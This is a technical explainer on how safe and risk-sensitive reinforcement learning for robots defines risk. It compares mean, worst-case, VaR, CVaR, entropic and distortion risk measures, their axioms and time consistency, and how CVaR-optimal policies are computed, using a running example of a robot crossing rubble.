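# How Risk Is Defined and Specified for Robots That Learn by Reinforcement

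## What risk means for a robot that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. In robotics, the program moves a leg, closes a gripper or turns a wheel, and after each move it receives a number that rates the result. A fall affects what the robot learns only to the extent that someone has included falls in the score or in a separate rule. The robot's builders therefore have to decide which bad outcomes count and how much. Researchers treat this as a question of risk, but they do not all define risk the same way.

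### The learning problem

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in some state, for instance its position, its joint angles and the objects around it. It takes an action and passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action and not on the path that led there. It also receives a reward, a single real number. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and learning means adjusting the policy. The sum of the rewards over one run is the return, which Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write as

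R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count.

The next state depends partly on chance, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The possible returns and their probabilities make up the policy's outcome distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) class this as risk-neutral control because it ignores the variance and higher moments of the distribution.

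A policy is poor early in training, and Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with little experience can damage or destroy its equipment. Developers therefore often do much of the training in simulation, where a physics program computes each next state and a fall damages no hardware, and then move the policy to the robot. Someone still has to choose a number for how bad a fall is, and how often the simulated robot falls depends on the simulator's assumptions about friction, mass and terrain.

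### What the mean leaves out

Take a legged robot that has to cross a damaged building. Where outcomes are bad it is convenient to work with the cost, the negative of the return, so that lower is better. A short route leads over rubble. In 98% of runs the robot gets across at a cost of 10, and in the other 2% it falls and the run costs 200. A detour always costs 18. The mean cost of the rubble is

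0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 13.8

and a robot that minimises mean cost takes the rubble. It would do the same if a fall cost 400, because the mean would then be 17.8; the detour wins only once a fall costs more than 410. Over a thousand crossings the rubble saves about 4,200 units, falls included. The owner of a large fleet of cheap robots might be content with that, while a rescue team with one robot and one crossing to make might not. Later sections apply other specifications to the same choice.

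García and Fernández reproduce an older example from Heger in which the trade-off between average and worst-case return is starker. Ignoring a small term common to both, one policy has a mean return of 311 and a worst return of 44, while the other returns 310 every time. Under the risk-neutral criterion, the first policy is better because its mean is one unit higher, even though its return can be 266 lower than the second's.

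A mean does not describe the shape of a distribution. Chapman (2022), in *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*, illustrates this with distributions that have the same expectation but quite different shapes, some of which an engineer would plainly prefer to others. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her autonomous car does not crash on average. They think that, beyond its mathematical convenience, expected cost is rarely well justified where risk matters, but they accept it where the costs are known to have no long tail.

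Minimising the worst possible cost instead can make a robot too cautious, because it ignores how likely that cost is. Such a robot takes the detour, where the worst cost is 18, over the rubble, where it is 200, and would do so even if falls on the rubble happened once in a million runs. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, view worst-case methods more favourably and credit them with great success in aerospace. For these methods to be suitable, they say, engineers must be able to bound the disturbances with reasonable certainty, the bounds must not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use.

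### Four meanings of risk

The field of safe and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning appears to have no general definition of risk. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reached this conclusion after searching for papers on the subject from January 2017 to August 2022. They found 418 and kept the 72 that met their criteria. At least four meanings are in use: harm, the chance of an error, the spread of costs, and ignorance about the world.

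Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, which engineers cite as Guide 51, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Its probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the robot on the rubble, these would be how often people are near the route, how often the robot falls, and whether a person underneath can get out of the way. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

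The word "combination" leaves open how probability and severity are combined. The obvious reading is to multiply them, but that makes a 2% chance of losing 200 equal to a 20% chance of losing 20, which not everyone will accept. *Foundations of Risk Measurement. I. Risk As Probable Loss* sets axioms for the relation "is at least as risky as" between distributions, and different sets of axioms give different measures. Standards also differ in the harm they cover. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the 2010 edition of the machinery standard ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property. If a robot falls in an empty building and breaks only itself, the damage therefore counts as harm under Guide 51 but is outside the scope of ISO 12100. The standard is under revision, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the new edition, was open for public comment until 14 September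 2026.

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state. The designer lists a set Φ of states that are undesirable or dangerous, a run ends if the robot enters one of them, and the risk of policy π from starting state x is

ρ^π(x) = P(some later state, or x itself, lies in Φ).

If a fall is the only error state, the rubble has a risk of 2% and the detour has none. Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The plant's yield is a natural choice for the return. They consider it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for the explosion from the yield when lives are at stake, and even with a large penalty, the operator would not know how probable an explosion is. Their definition needs no such penalty, but it does not account for severity, since every state in Φ counts alike. Majumdar and Pavone raise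 the same difficulty about limits on the probability that cost exceeds some threshold. Such limits suit yes-or-no events like collisions, but they do not account for how far costs exceed the threshold.

Other researchers define risk by the distribution of the return or cost, using either its spread or its bad tail. García and Fernández describe one line of work that uses the variance of the return and another that uses its worst outcome. One drawback of variance is that lucky runs raise it as much as unlucky ones. Wang and Chapman mention an alternative, the upper semideviation, which averages only the amounts by which costs exceed their mean. It is about 3.7 for the rubble and zero for the detour. Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, also focuses on the bad tail.

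Error probability and spread can rank policies differently. Geibel and Wysotzki use a grid of 36 cells with error states along two edges, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for anything else, and moves that go astray 21% of the time. All policies on this grid have the same worst outcome. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible, because it fails reliably and so its return varies little. Two variants of the rubble example show this disagreement numerically.

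| Route | Mean cost | Chance of a fall | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble, a fall costs 200 | 13.8 | 2% | 26.6 |
| Rubble, a fall costs 400 | 17.8 | 2% | 54.6 |
| Steep ramp where the robot always falls, at a cost of 200 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Detour | 18 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the cost of a fall doubles the standard deviation but does not change the error probability. The ramp has the highest mean cost and error probability of any route, but the same standard deviation as the detour. None of the three columns necessarily reflects harm to people. If the robot falls onto a bystander, the severity as Guide 51 defines it rises steeply, but the cost in the table stays at 200 unless the designer accounted for bystanders when setting it.

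Ignorance about the world is another kind of risk, because it makes the figures themselves uncertain. Suppose the 2% estimate came from fifty trial crossings with one fall. The rubble is better on average only if the true fall rate is below about 4.2%, and a robot whose true rate was exactly 4.2% would still fall at most once in fifty crossings about 37% of the time. So the trials are weak evidence that the rubble is the better route even on average. Five thousand crossings with a hundred falls would give the same estimates of the mean, the error probability and the spread, but far better grounds for relying on them. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes this kind of risk in the learning problem. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and a utility function makes it averse to the bad outcomes that its ignorance leaves possible.

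### Chance, ignorance and unstructured environments

The two sources of doubt are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability of a random event, which remains however much data one gathers. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes them this way. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) suggests a useful test, imagining that the environment is fully known and seeing what uncertainty is left. In Tetris, the shape of the next piece would still be random, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Not knowing in advance which arcade game the agent will have to play is epistemic. For a walking robot, gravel that shifts a little differently under each footstep creates aleatoric uncertainty, while wet tiles create epistemic uncertainty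 if the robot has trained only on dry floors.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues formalize the distinction as two kinds of risk. A set of transitions is a "domain risk" if, for every one of them, the same action in the same state could have led to a better outcome. A random slip is the standard example. The set is an "exploration risk" if, for every transition, the agent's confidence in its own model of that transition is below one threshold and the transition's value is below another. A hole in the floor of an otherwise predictable building is only an exploration risk, because a robot with enough experience can avoid it altogether, whereas no amount of experience stops loose gravel from shifting. The definitions allow a set to be both kinds of risk, as a slippery patch is to a robot that knows nothing yet.

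The boundary also depends on what the robot can sense. If a robot sees only a slab's colour, whether the slab will tip is a matter of chance, but a robot that can press on the slab with a foot before stepping can find out. A 2% fall rate is therefore aleatoric only relative to the robot's current sensors, and better sensors might lower the rate.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are estimated differently. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI and Robot Learning* (2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as relatively straightforward to estimate with ordinary statistical methods. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires considering several models at once, in the form of a set, an ensemble or a probability distribution over a model's parameters. Suppose an engineer trains five fall predictors on the same crossings. On dry rubble, all five predict about a 2% chance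 of a fall. On wet rubble, for which there are no data, their predictions might range from 1% to 30%, and this disagreement indicates that the robot is outside the conditions covered by the training data. A single predictor would give only one figure for the wet rubble, without that warning.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most in an unstructured environment, one whose layout, objects, people and hazards nobody fixed or listed in advance. A home is unstructured, as is the damaged building with its rubble, but a welding cell is structured. In *Introduction*, their preface to a special issue on robot autonomy, Schlenoff, Balakirsky and Christensen write that robots perform extremely well where objects are in well-known, predictable locations, and have been adopted mostly for repetitive work such as painting and welding. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* attributes the difficulty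 of human environments to their complexity, inherent uncertainty and the very large number of variables needed to describe their state.

Each meaning of risk depends on someone describing the possible outcomes, and in an unstructured environment any such description is incomplete. Geibel and Wysotzki's definition needs a set of error states. Guide 51 warns that "safe" means protected only from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards. The 2% in the rubble example covers falls on the kind of rubble the robot has already crossed, but not the danger from a live cable behind the next slab.

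## Mathematical arguments about how to measure risk

To rank plans by risk, a robot needs a risk measure, which is a rule that turns each plan's possible costs and their probabilities into one number. The mean and the worst case are both risk measures, and for the rubble they give 13.8 and 200, compared with 18 for the detour. Many other measures lie between the mean and the worst case. One way to choose among them is to list the properties, or axioms, that any sensible measure should have, and then work out which measures have them all.

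### Six axioms and an imaginary deposit

Majumdar and Pavone take this approach for robots. They imagine a government body, the Robot Certification Agency, which lets an owner operate a robot only after the owner has deposited enough money to cover what it may cost in crashes, repairs, fuel and wear. If Z is the random cost of operation, the deposit ρ(Z) is the risk as the agency perceives it. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean of Z and a very cautious one for the worst possible value. The story works only if costs are in money, so Majumdar and Pavone assume this before they state six axioms:

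- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). If one car costs less than another in both sun and rain, its deposit cannot be the larger.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A fixed fee of c raises the deposit by c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
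- Comonotone additivity: if Z and Z′ rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots that always fail on the same days are no hedge for each other.
- Law invariance: if Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). When sun and rain are equally likely, a robot that costs 1 in sun and 10 in rain needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 in sun and 1 in rain.

The first four come from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed them in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Researchers call a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. The last two also have a history in finance. As a sign of how far these ideas have spread, Majumdar and Pavone mention that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for banks, replacing a non-coherent measure, value at risk, with a coherent one, conditional value at risk.

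How convincing the axioms are depends on how well the deposit interpretation fits the robot. Positive homogeneity is hard to dispute when multiplying every cost by 100 only changes the currency. It is less convincing when the multiplication means that the robot does 100 times the damage, because an owner who can pay for one wrecked machine may go bankrupt over a hundred. Many costs in robotics are also not money. Majumdar and Pavone contrast their assumption with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method whose costs are squared deviations and squared control effort. A deposit cannot cover a squared joint angle, so the axioms need some other justification for such costs.

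Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about two of the six axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Both concern diversification, which makes sense for a fleet of robots or for tasks that a robot could do separately. But a humanoid robot might minimise the sum of a penalty for leaning its torso and a penalty for looking away from a target. It cannot control its posture and its gaze separately, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop or replace the two axioms for such low-level control, but they think the other four should hold in any robotics application.

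### What goes wrong without them

Some popular measures fail one or more of the axioms, and Majumdar and Pavone use small examples to show what can go wrong. The first example uses mean plus variance, E[Z] + β Var[Z], where β sets how much the spread counts. Under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller is never better and is worse under the first disturbance. But with β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so the robot would choose the second. The first controller's low cost of 1 widens the spread, and the measure penalizes this more than it rewards the lower mean. The measure therefore violates monotonicity. A β below about 0.44 gives the right order here, but if all the costs were ten times larger, β would have to be below about 0.044.

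The other example concerns value at risk, or VaR. At level α it is the smallest cost z that the actual cost exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

VaR does not measure how far costs exceed its threshold. Suppose one plan costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰ with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the first plan has a VaR of 2 and the second has a VaR of 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second plan despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion. Chance constraints, which limit the probability of a high cost, have the same flaw because they amount to limits on VaR. In the rubble example, VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, and it would still be 10 if a fall cost a million.

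Subadditivity is the axiom that VaR fails. With two robots on the rubble and α = 0.03, each robot alone has a VaR of 10, because it falls only 2% of the time. If the robots fall independently, at least one falls 3.96% of the time, which is more than 3%, so the VaR of their joint cost is 210. The agency would ask for a deposit of 10 for each robot and 210 for the pair. An owner could cut the total deposit from 210 to 20 by registering the robots separately, without making anyone safer.

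Entropic risk, which is popular in control theory, weights costs exponentially:

Ent_θ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)]

A larger θ means stronger aversion to risk. Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance but fails the other three axioms. At θ = 0.005, the rubble has an entropic risk of 16.2 and the robot takes that route. If every cost doubles, the rubble's risk rises to 41.5 while the detour's rises only to 36, so the robot switches to the detour. If the costs doubled only because the currency changed, the switch is a mistake, which the engineer can avoid by halving θ. But if the damage really doubled, the owner may want the extra caution.

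The table gives the value of each measure for the rubble. Every measure in it gives 18 for the detour, whose cost is certain.

| Measure | Axioms satisfied | Rubble | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | All six | 13.8 | Rubble |
| Worst case | All six | 200 | Detour |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.1 | All six | 48 | Detour |
| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | All except subadditivity | 10 | Rubble |
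| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | Monotonicity, translation invariance, law invariance | 20.8 | Detour |
| Mean plus variance, β = 1 | Translation invariance, law invariance | 721.4 | Detour |

Mean plus variance satisfies both law invariance and translation invariance, since adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone's table lists only law invariance for this measure.

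### Conditional value at risk and distortion measures

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. One formula for it averages VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

For the rubble at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 2% of runs that end in a fall and another 8% that go normally. Their average is (0.02 × 200 + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = 48. In the example where VaR fails, CVaR at 0.3 is about 2.7 for the plan with small costs and about 6.7 billion for the other, so the robot reverses its choice.

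Many texts describe CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when a single cost has positive probability. The rubble's VaR at 0.1 is 10, every run costs at least 10, and the mean over all runs is 13.8 rather than 48. A second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids the problem and is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[max(Z − w, 0)] }

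With w = 10 it gives 10 + 10 × 0.02 × 190 = 48 again. Here w acts as a budget, and the second term penalises the average overrun.

Papers define α differently. Here a small α means strong aversion to risk, but some papers use 1 − α instead, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here. Others average the lowest rewards instead of the highest costs.

For any α of at least 0.02, the rubble's CVaR is 10 + 3.8/α, which equals the detour's 18 at α = 0.475. The robot takes the detour when α is below that level and the rubble when α is above it. CVaR satisfies all six axioms at every α, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between α = 0.4 (the detour) and α = 0.5 (the rubble), and someone has to choose α on other grounds.

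A mixture of CVaRs at different levels also satisfies the axioms. Half the mean (which is CVaR at α = 1) plus half of CVaR at 0.1 gives 30.9 for the rubble. Majumdar and Pavone report a representation theorem that every measure satisfying all six axioms has this form:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

where ν is a set of non-negative weights on the levels between 0 and 1 that add up to one. They call these measures distortion risk metrics and recommend them for robots. How to choose ν is an open question, and one of their suggestions is to learn it from how people judge risk.

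The word "distortion" comes from another way to write the same measures. For costs that are never negative,

ρ(Z) = ∫₀^∞ h(P(Z > z)) dz

where h is a concave function that rises from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1 and replaces each probability with a larger or equal one. For the rubble this gives 10 + 190 h(0.02). Only one value of h matters, namely the probability that the robot uses in place of the true 2%. Once h(0.02) exceeds about 4.2%, the robot takes the detour. For CVaR at 0.1 the function is h(p) = min(p/0.1, 1), which turns 2% into 20%.

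The theorem requires that any event can be split into smaller events, but Majumdar and Pavone set up their problem with a finite number of outcomes. With only two outcomes, whose probabilities are 30% and 70%, no two different assignments of costs have the same distribution, so law invariance excludes nothing. A measure could then give the 30% outcome a weight of 0.9 when it has the higher cost, and the 70% outcome a weight of 0.2 when it has the higher cost. This measure satisfies all six axioms but is not a mixture of CVaRs, since any such mixture would give the 70% outcome a weight of at least 0.7 in the second case. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) states a related result with the condition included. Without comonotone additivity, any measure that satisfies the other five axioms is the largest value over some set of mixtures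 of CVaRs.

### Risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

A second representation theorem links aversion to risk with distrust of the model. Any coherent measure can be written as

ρ(Z) = max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z]

where 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions. It is as if an adversary picked the distribution from 𝒫 that is worst for the robot, and the robot then computed an ordinary mean. The mean itself corresponds to a set with only the original distribution in it, and the worst case to the set of all distributions over the same outcomes.

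For CVaR at level α, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. At α = 0.1 the adversary raises the chance of a fall from 2% to 20%, and the mean cost becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48. At α = 0.475 the chance of a fall becomes 4.2%, and the rubble and the detour cost the same on average. A robot that minimises CVaR therefore guards against a wrong fall rate as well as bad luck. If the true rate on wet rubble might be 30%, an engineer starting from the 2% estimate would need α ≤ 0.067 to cover it.

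Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to runs of many steps. Their adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at each step by different factors, but the product of the factors along any run cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the adversary could make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions in the same run about 3.2 times as likely each. They prove that the mean cost under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the total cost.

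This protection is limited because multipliers affect only events that already have a positive probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. This matters in a damaged building. If the model assigns zero probability to a live cable behind the next slab, that probability stays zero whatever the multiplier.

A more direct way to handle ignorance is to apply the risk measure to it separately. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random and applies the risk measure only to the spread of the policy's mean return across the possible sets of probabilities. Suppose the true fall rate is 1% with probability 0.8 and 6% with probability 0.2, which averages to 2%. The rubble's mean cost is then 11.9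 at the lower rate and 21.4 at the higher, and CVaR at 0.2 over these two means is 21.4. Applied to the costs of individual runs, CVaR at the same level is 29, because it also includes the chance of a fall within each run. Anyone who reports a CVaR therefore has to say which kind of uncertainty it covers.

Sensitivity to rare, extreme costs also has a statistical price. Shapiro and Li consider data in which a small fraction ε of observations is replaced by one far-off value κ. For CVaR and the other mixtures,

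ρ(contaminated data) ≥ (1 − ε) ρ(original data) + εκ

so even a tiny ε can move the measure by any amount if κ is large enough. VaR hardly moves as long as ε is well below α. Suppose one rubble crossing in ten thousand has a recorded cost of a million. CVaR at 0.1 jumps from 48 to about 1,048, the mean jumps from 13.8 to about 114, and VaR stays at 10. If the entry is a typing error, VaR is the only one of the three that still gives a sensible figure. If it is a real disaster, VaR misses it, as it missed the cost of ten billion. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors regard CVaR's sensitivity as an advantage. For a robot, the answer depends on whether anyone has checked the extreme records, and the axioms do not help with that.

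### Risk over many steps

So far each plan has had one total cost and one moment of decision. A robot that acts step by step learns more as it goes and can reassess its risk at each step. There are two main ways to do this. A static measure applies ρ once, to the total cost of the run as seen from the start. A nested measure applies a one-step measure repeatedly, from the last step back to the first:

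Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + … + ρ(Z_N) …))

where Z₀, Z₁, … are the costs of the individual steps, and each ρ uses the information available at that step. With the mean the two agree, but with CVaR they generally do not.

Suppose the building has a third route, behind a closed door that leads with equal probability to corridor A or corridor B. In A, the total cost is 28 with probability one third and 8 otherwise. In B, it is 20 with probability one third and 16 otherwise. The rescue team uses CVaR at α = 2/3, the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes, and accepts a route if its risk is no higher than the detour's 18. The CVaR is 18 in A (the average of 28 and 8) and also 18 in B (the average of 20 and 16), so the team would accept the route whichever corridor the robot finds. Before the door opens, there are six equally likely outcomes, and the worst four (28, 20, 16 and 16) average 20,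 so the team rejects the route.

Majumdar and Pavone use a tree of this kind, adapted from Artzner and colleagues, and call the result irrational. The result violates time consistency, which *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines for a sequence of risk measures, one for each step. If two plans have the same immediate cost, and the first is no riskier than the second in every possible situation at the next step, then the first must be no riskier now.

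Nested measures satisfy this condition by construction. In the example, nested CVaR assigns 18 to each corridor and then takes the CVaR of those values, which is also 18, so the team accepts the route both before and after the door opens. Nested measures also suit dynamic programming, the standard method of finding a policy by working backwards, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. For instance, the planner in Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Expected Values*, scores an action by the CVaR of its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. They prove that the planner's expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulated runs. The guarantee covers only nested CVaR, which they distinguish from the CVaR of the total return.

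However, a nested value is hard to interpret. Suppose the same six outcomes are rearranged, with 28, 20 and 16 in corridor A and 16, 8 and 8 in corridor B. The distribution of total cost has not changed, so static CVaR is still 20, but nested CVaR rises from 18 to 21 because the corridors now have values of 24 and 12. Two routes with the same distribution of total cost can therefore have different nested risks, which law invariance was meant to rule out. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nesting distortion measures. They concede that the result is harder to interpret than a measure of the total cost, and ask whether this tension is avoidable.

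Nested measures can also be very cautious. Suppose the robot falls only if it slips on three slabs in a row, and each slip has a 2% chance. The probability of a fall is 8 in a million. Static CVaR at 0.1 raises it at most tenfold, to 8 in 100,000. Nested CVaR multiplies the chance of a slip by ten at each slab, which raises the probability of a fall to 0.8%, a thousand times the true probability. With the usual costs of 10 and 200, the static risk is about 10.02 and the nested risk about 11.5. Chow and colleagues explain the difference in terms of an adversary, who can do the worst at every step under a nested measure but has a single budget for the whole run under a static one. Under a nested measure, the same α therefore produces more caution in a run with more risky steps, and changing the length of a time step can change how cautious the measure is.

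According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), reinforcement learning papers often use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although a dynamic risk measure is any sequence of risk assessments over time and does not have to be nested or time-consistent.

Very few measures of the total cost are both law-invariant and time-consistent. Shapiro and Li note that among coherent, law-invariant measures, only the mean and the worst case can be broken down into one-step measures of the same kind. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the same two and adds that if coherence is not required, the measures that qualify are the entropic family. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that the restriction to entropic measures already appears with two periods. Entropic risk is time-consistent because the mean of exp(θZ) can be computed one step at a time,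 with the same θ throughout. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), time consistency can fail if θ varies over time or with the robot's information.

This result is awkward for Majumdar and Pavone's programme because they wanted measures between the mean and the worst case. If the six axioms must hold for the total cost and the assessment must also be time-consistent in this sense, only those two extremes remain. An engineer who wants something in between has to drop at least one of these requirements. Entropic risk violates three of the axioms, nested CVaR is not law-invariant for the total cost, and static CVaR allows earlier and later assessments at the same α to disagree.

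The last of these may be less serious than it looks, because it depends on how the robot measures risk later. The worst two thirds of the original six outcomes contain one of the three outcomes in corridor A and all three in corridor B. To agree with the original assessment, a later one should therefore use α = 1/3 in A and α = 1 in B. The CVaRs are then 28 and 17.3. Their average, weighted by each corridor's share of the tail (a quarter for A and three quarters for B), is 20, the same as the original CVaR. According to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), Godin showed in 2016 that, under technical conditions, a policy with the best static CVaR is time-consistent for a CVaR whose α varies over time, though the right sequence of levels is not easy to work out. More generally, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, Shapiro and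 Li construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal.

A team that commits to static CVaR at the start can follow it through without contradiction, as long as the robot does not reapply the original α at every step.

### Finding a policy with the best static CVaR

The calculation with the two corridors is a case of a general decomposition, which Pflug and Pichler proved for a fixed policy. If s′ is the next state and P(s′) its probability, then

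CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z given s′)

where the multipliers ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and the products P(s′)ξ(s′) add up to one. Each next state gets its own level, αξ(s′). In the example the multipliers were 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

Chow and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm. They added the current risk level to the robot's state and worked backwards, choosing the best action for each combination of state and level. They claimed that the method finds the optimal policy for static CVaR at all levels of α at once. Since the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can approximate it with a finite grid. Later researchers built algorithms on the result, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

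*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproves the claim of optimality with a counterexample that has one decision. Outcomes are rewards, so CVaR averages the lowest ones. The robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 it can gamble, for a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6, or play safe for a reward of 0. In state 2 it always receives 10. At α = 0.5, gambling has a CVaR of −14 and playing safe has a CVaR of 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm's formula gives 4.

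The error comes from the order of the steps. In the real problem, the robot first commits to a policy, and the worst half of that policy's outcomes then determines its CVaR. Let ζ be the share of this worst half that belongs to state 1. The gambling policy's value is lowest at ζ = 0.4, where it is −14, and the safe policy's value is lowest at ζ = 1, where it is 0. The algorithm instead lets the robot pick its action after ζ is known. The robot then plays safe when ζ is below 0.6 and gambles when it is above, so the lowest value it can get is 4. No actual policy can switch in this way, because ζ exists only in the calculation and the robot can't observe it. Using a finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error.

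The decomposition is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar decomposition works for optimising VaR. The VaR formula has a maximum where the CVaR formula, written in terms of rewards, has a minimum, and two maximisations can be swapped without changing the result. VaR is therefore easier to optimise correctly in this case, although the axioms exclude it because it fails subadditivity.

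Godbout and Durand show that the algorithm's value is accurate only if one can assign a risk level to every partial run in a way that fits the true worst outcomes, the transition probabilities and the policy's own actions. Otherwise, the algorithm overstates the policy's CVaR of reward, so the policy looks less risky than it is. They also prove that sometimes no single policy works for all risk levels. In another example from Hau and colleagues, the best of three actions depends on the initial α. One is best below 0.375, another between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the third above that. All three cases can lead to the same state with the same current risk level of 0.5, where a single policy would have to take three different actions. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each α of interest.

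An older method avoids the error by having the robot track its accumulated cost instead of a risk level. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the method to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, with later extensions to general utility functions and to mixtures of CVaRs. The method starts from the formula with the budget w. For a fixed w, the only random part is the overrun, max(Z − w, 0), and minimising its mean is an ordinary problem once the state includes the cost so far. A final search over w gives the best CVaR. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect this method.

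This approach has two practical weaknesses. The running cost is a continuous quantity with no natural upper limit, and the robot receives no signal about its overrun until the end of the run. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out a theoretical one. The usual backward calculation converges to the right answer only if it starts from a narrow class of functions. On the larger class of bounded functions, which is more natural for a learning program, it converges to zero everywhere, so the result contains no information.

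Their fix counts each overrun when it happens. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 18, the robot has used 12, and a fall brings the total to 200. The older method counts the overrun of 182 at the end, while the new one counts it when the robot falls. The total overrun is the same, so the best policy is too. Muni and colleagues prove that the revised calculation converges from any bounded starting point and that the budget can be kept within fixed limits. Assuming that rewards are never positive, they then approximate the budget with a grid and bound the resulting error.

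Muni and colleagues also claim to obtain optimal policies for all risk levels in a single run. This is compatible with Godbout and Durand's impossibility proof, which concerns policies that depend on the state and the current risk level. Muni and colleagues' policies depend instead on the state and the remaining budget. A different α means a different starting budget, and two robots in the same place can act differently if their remaining budgets differ.

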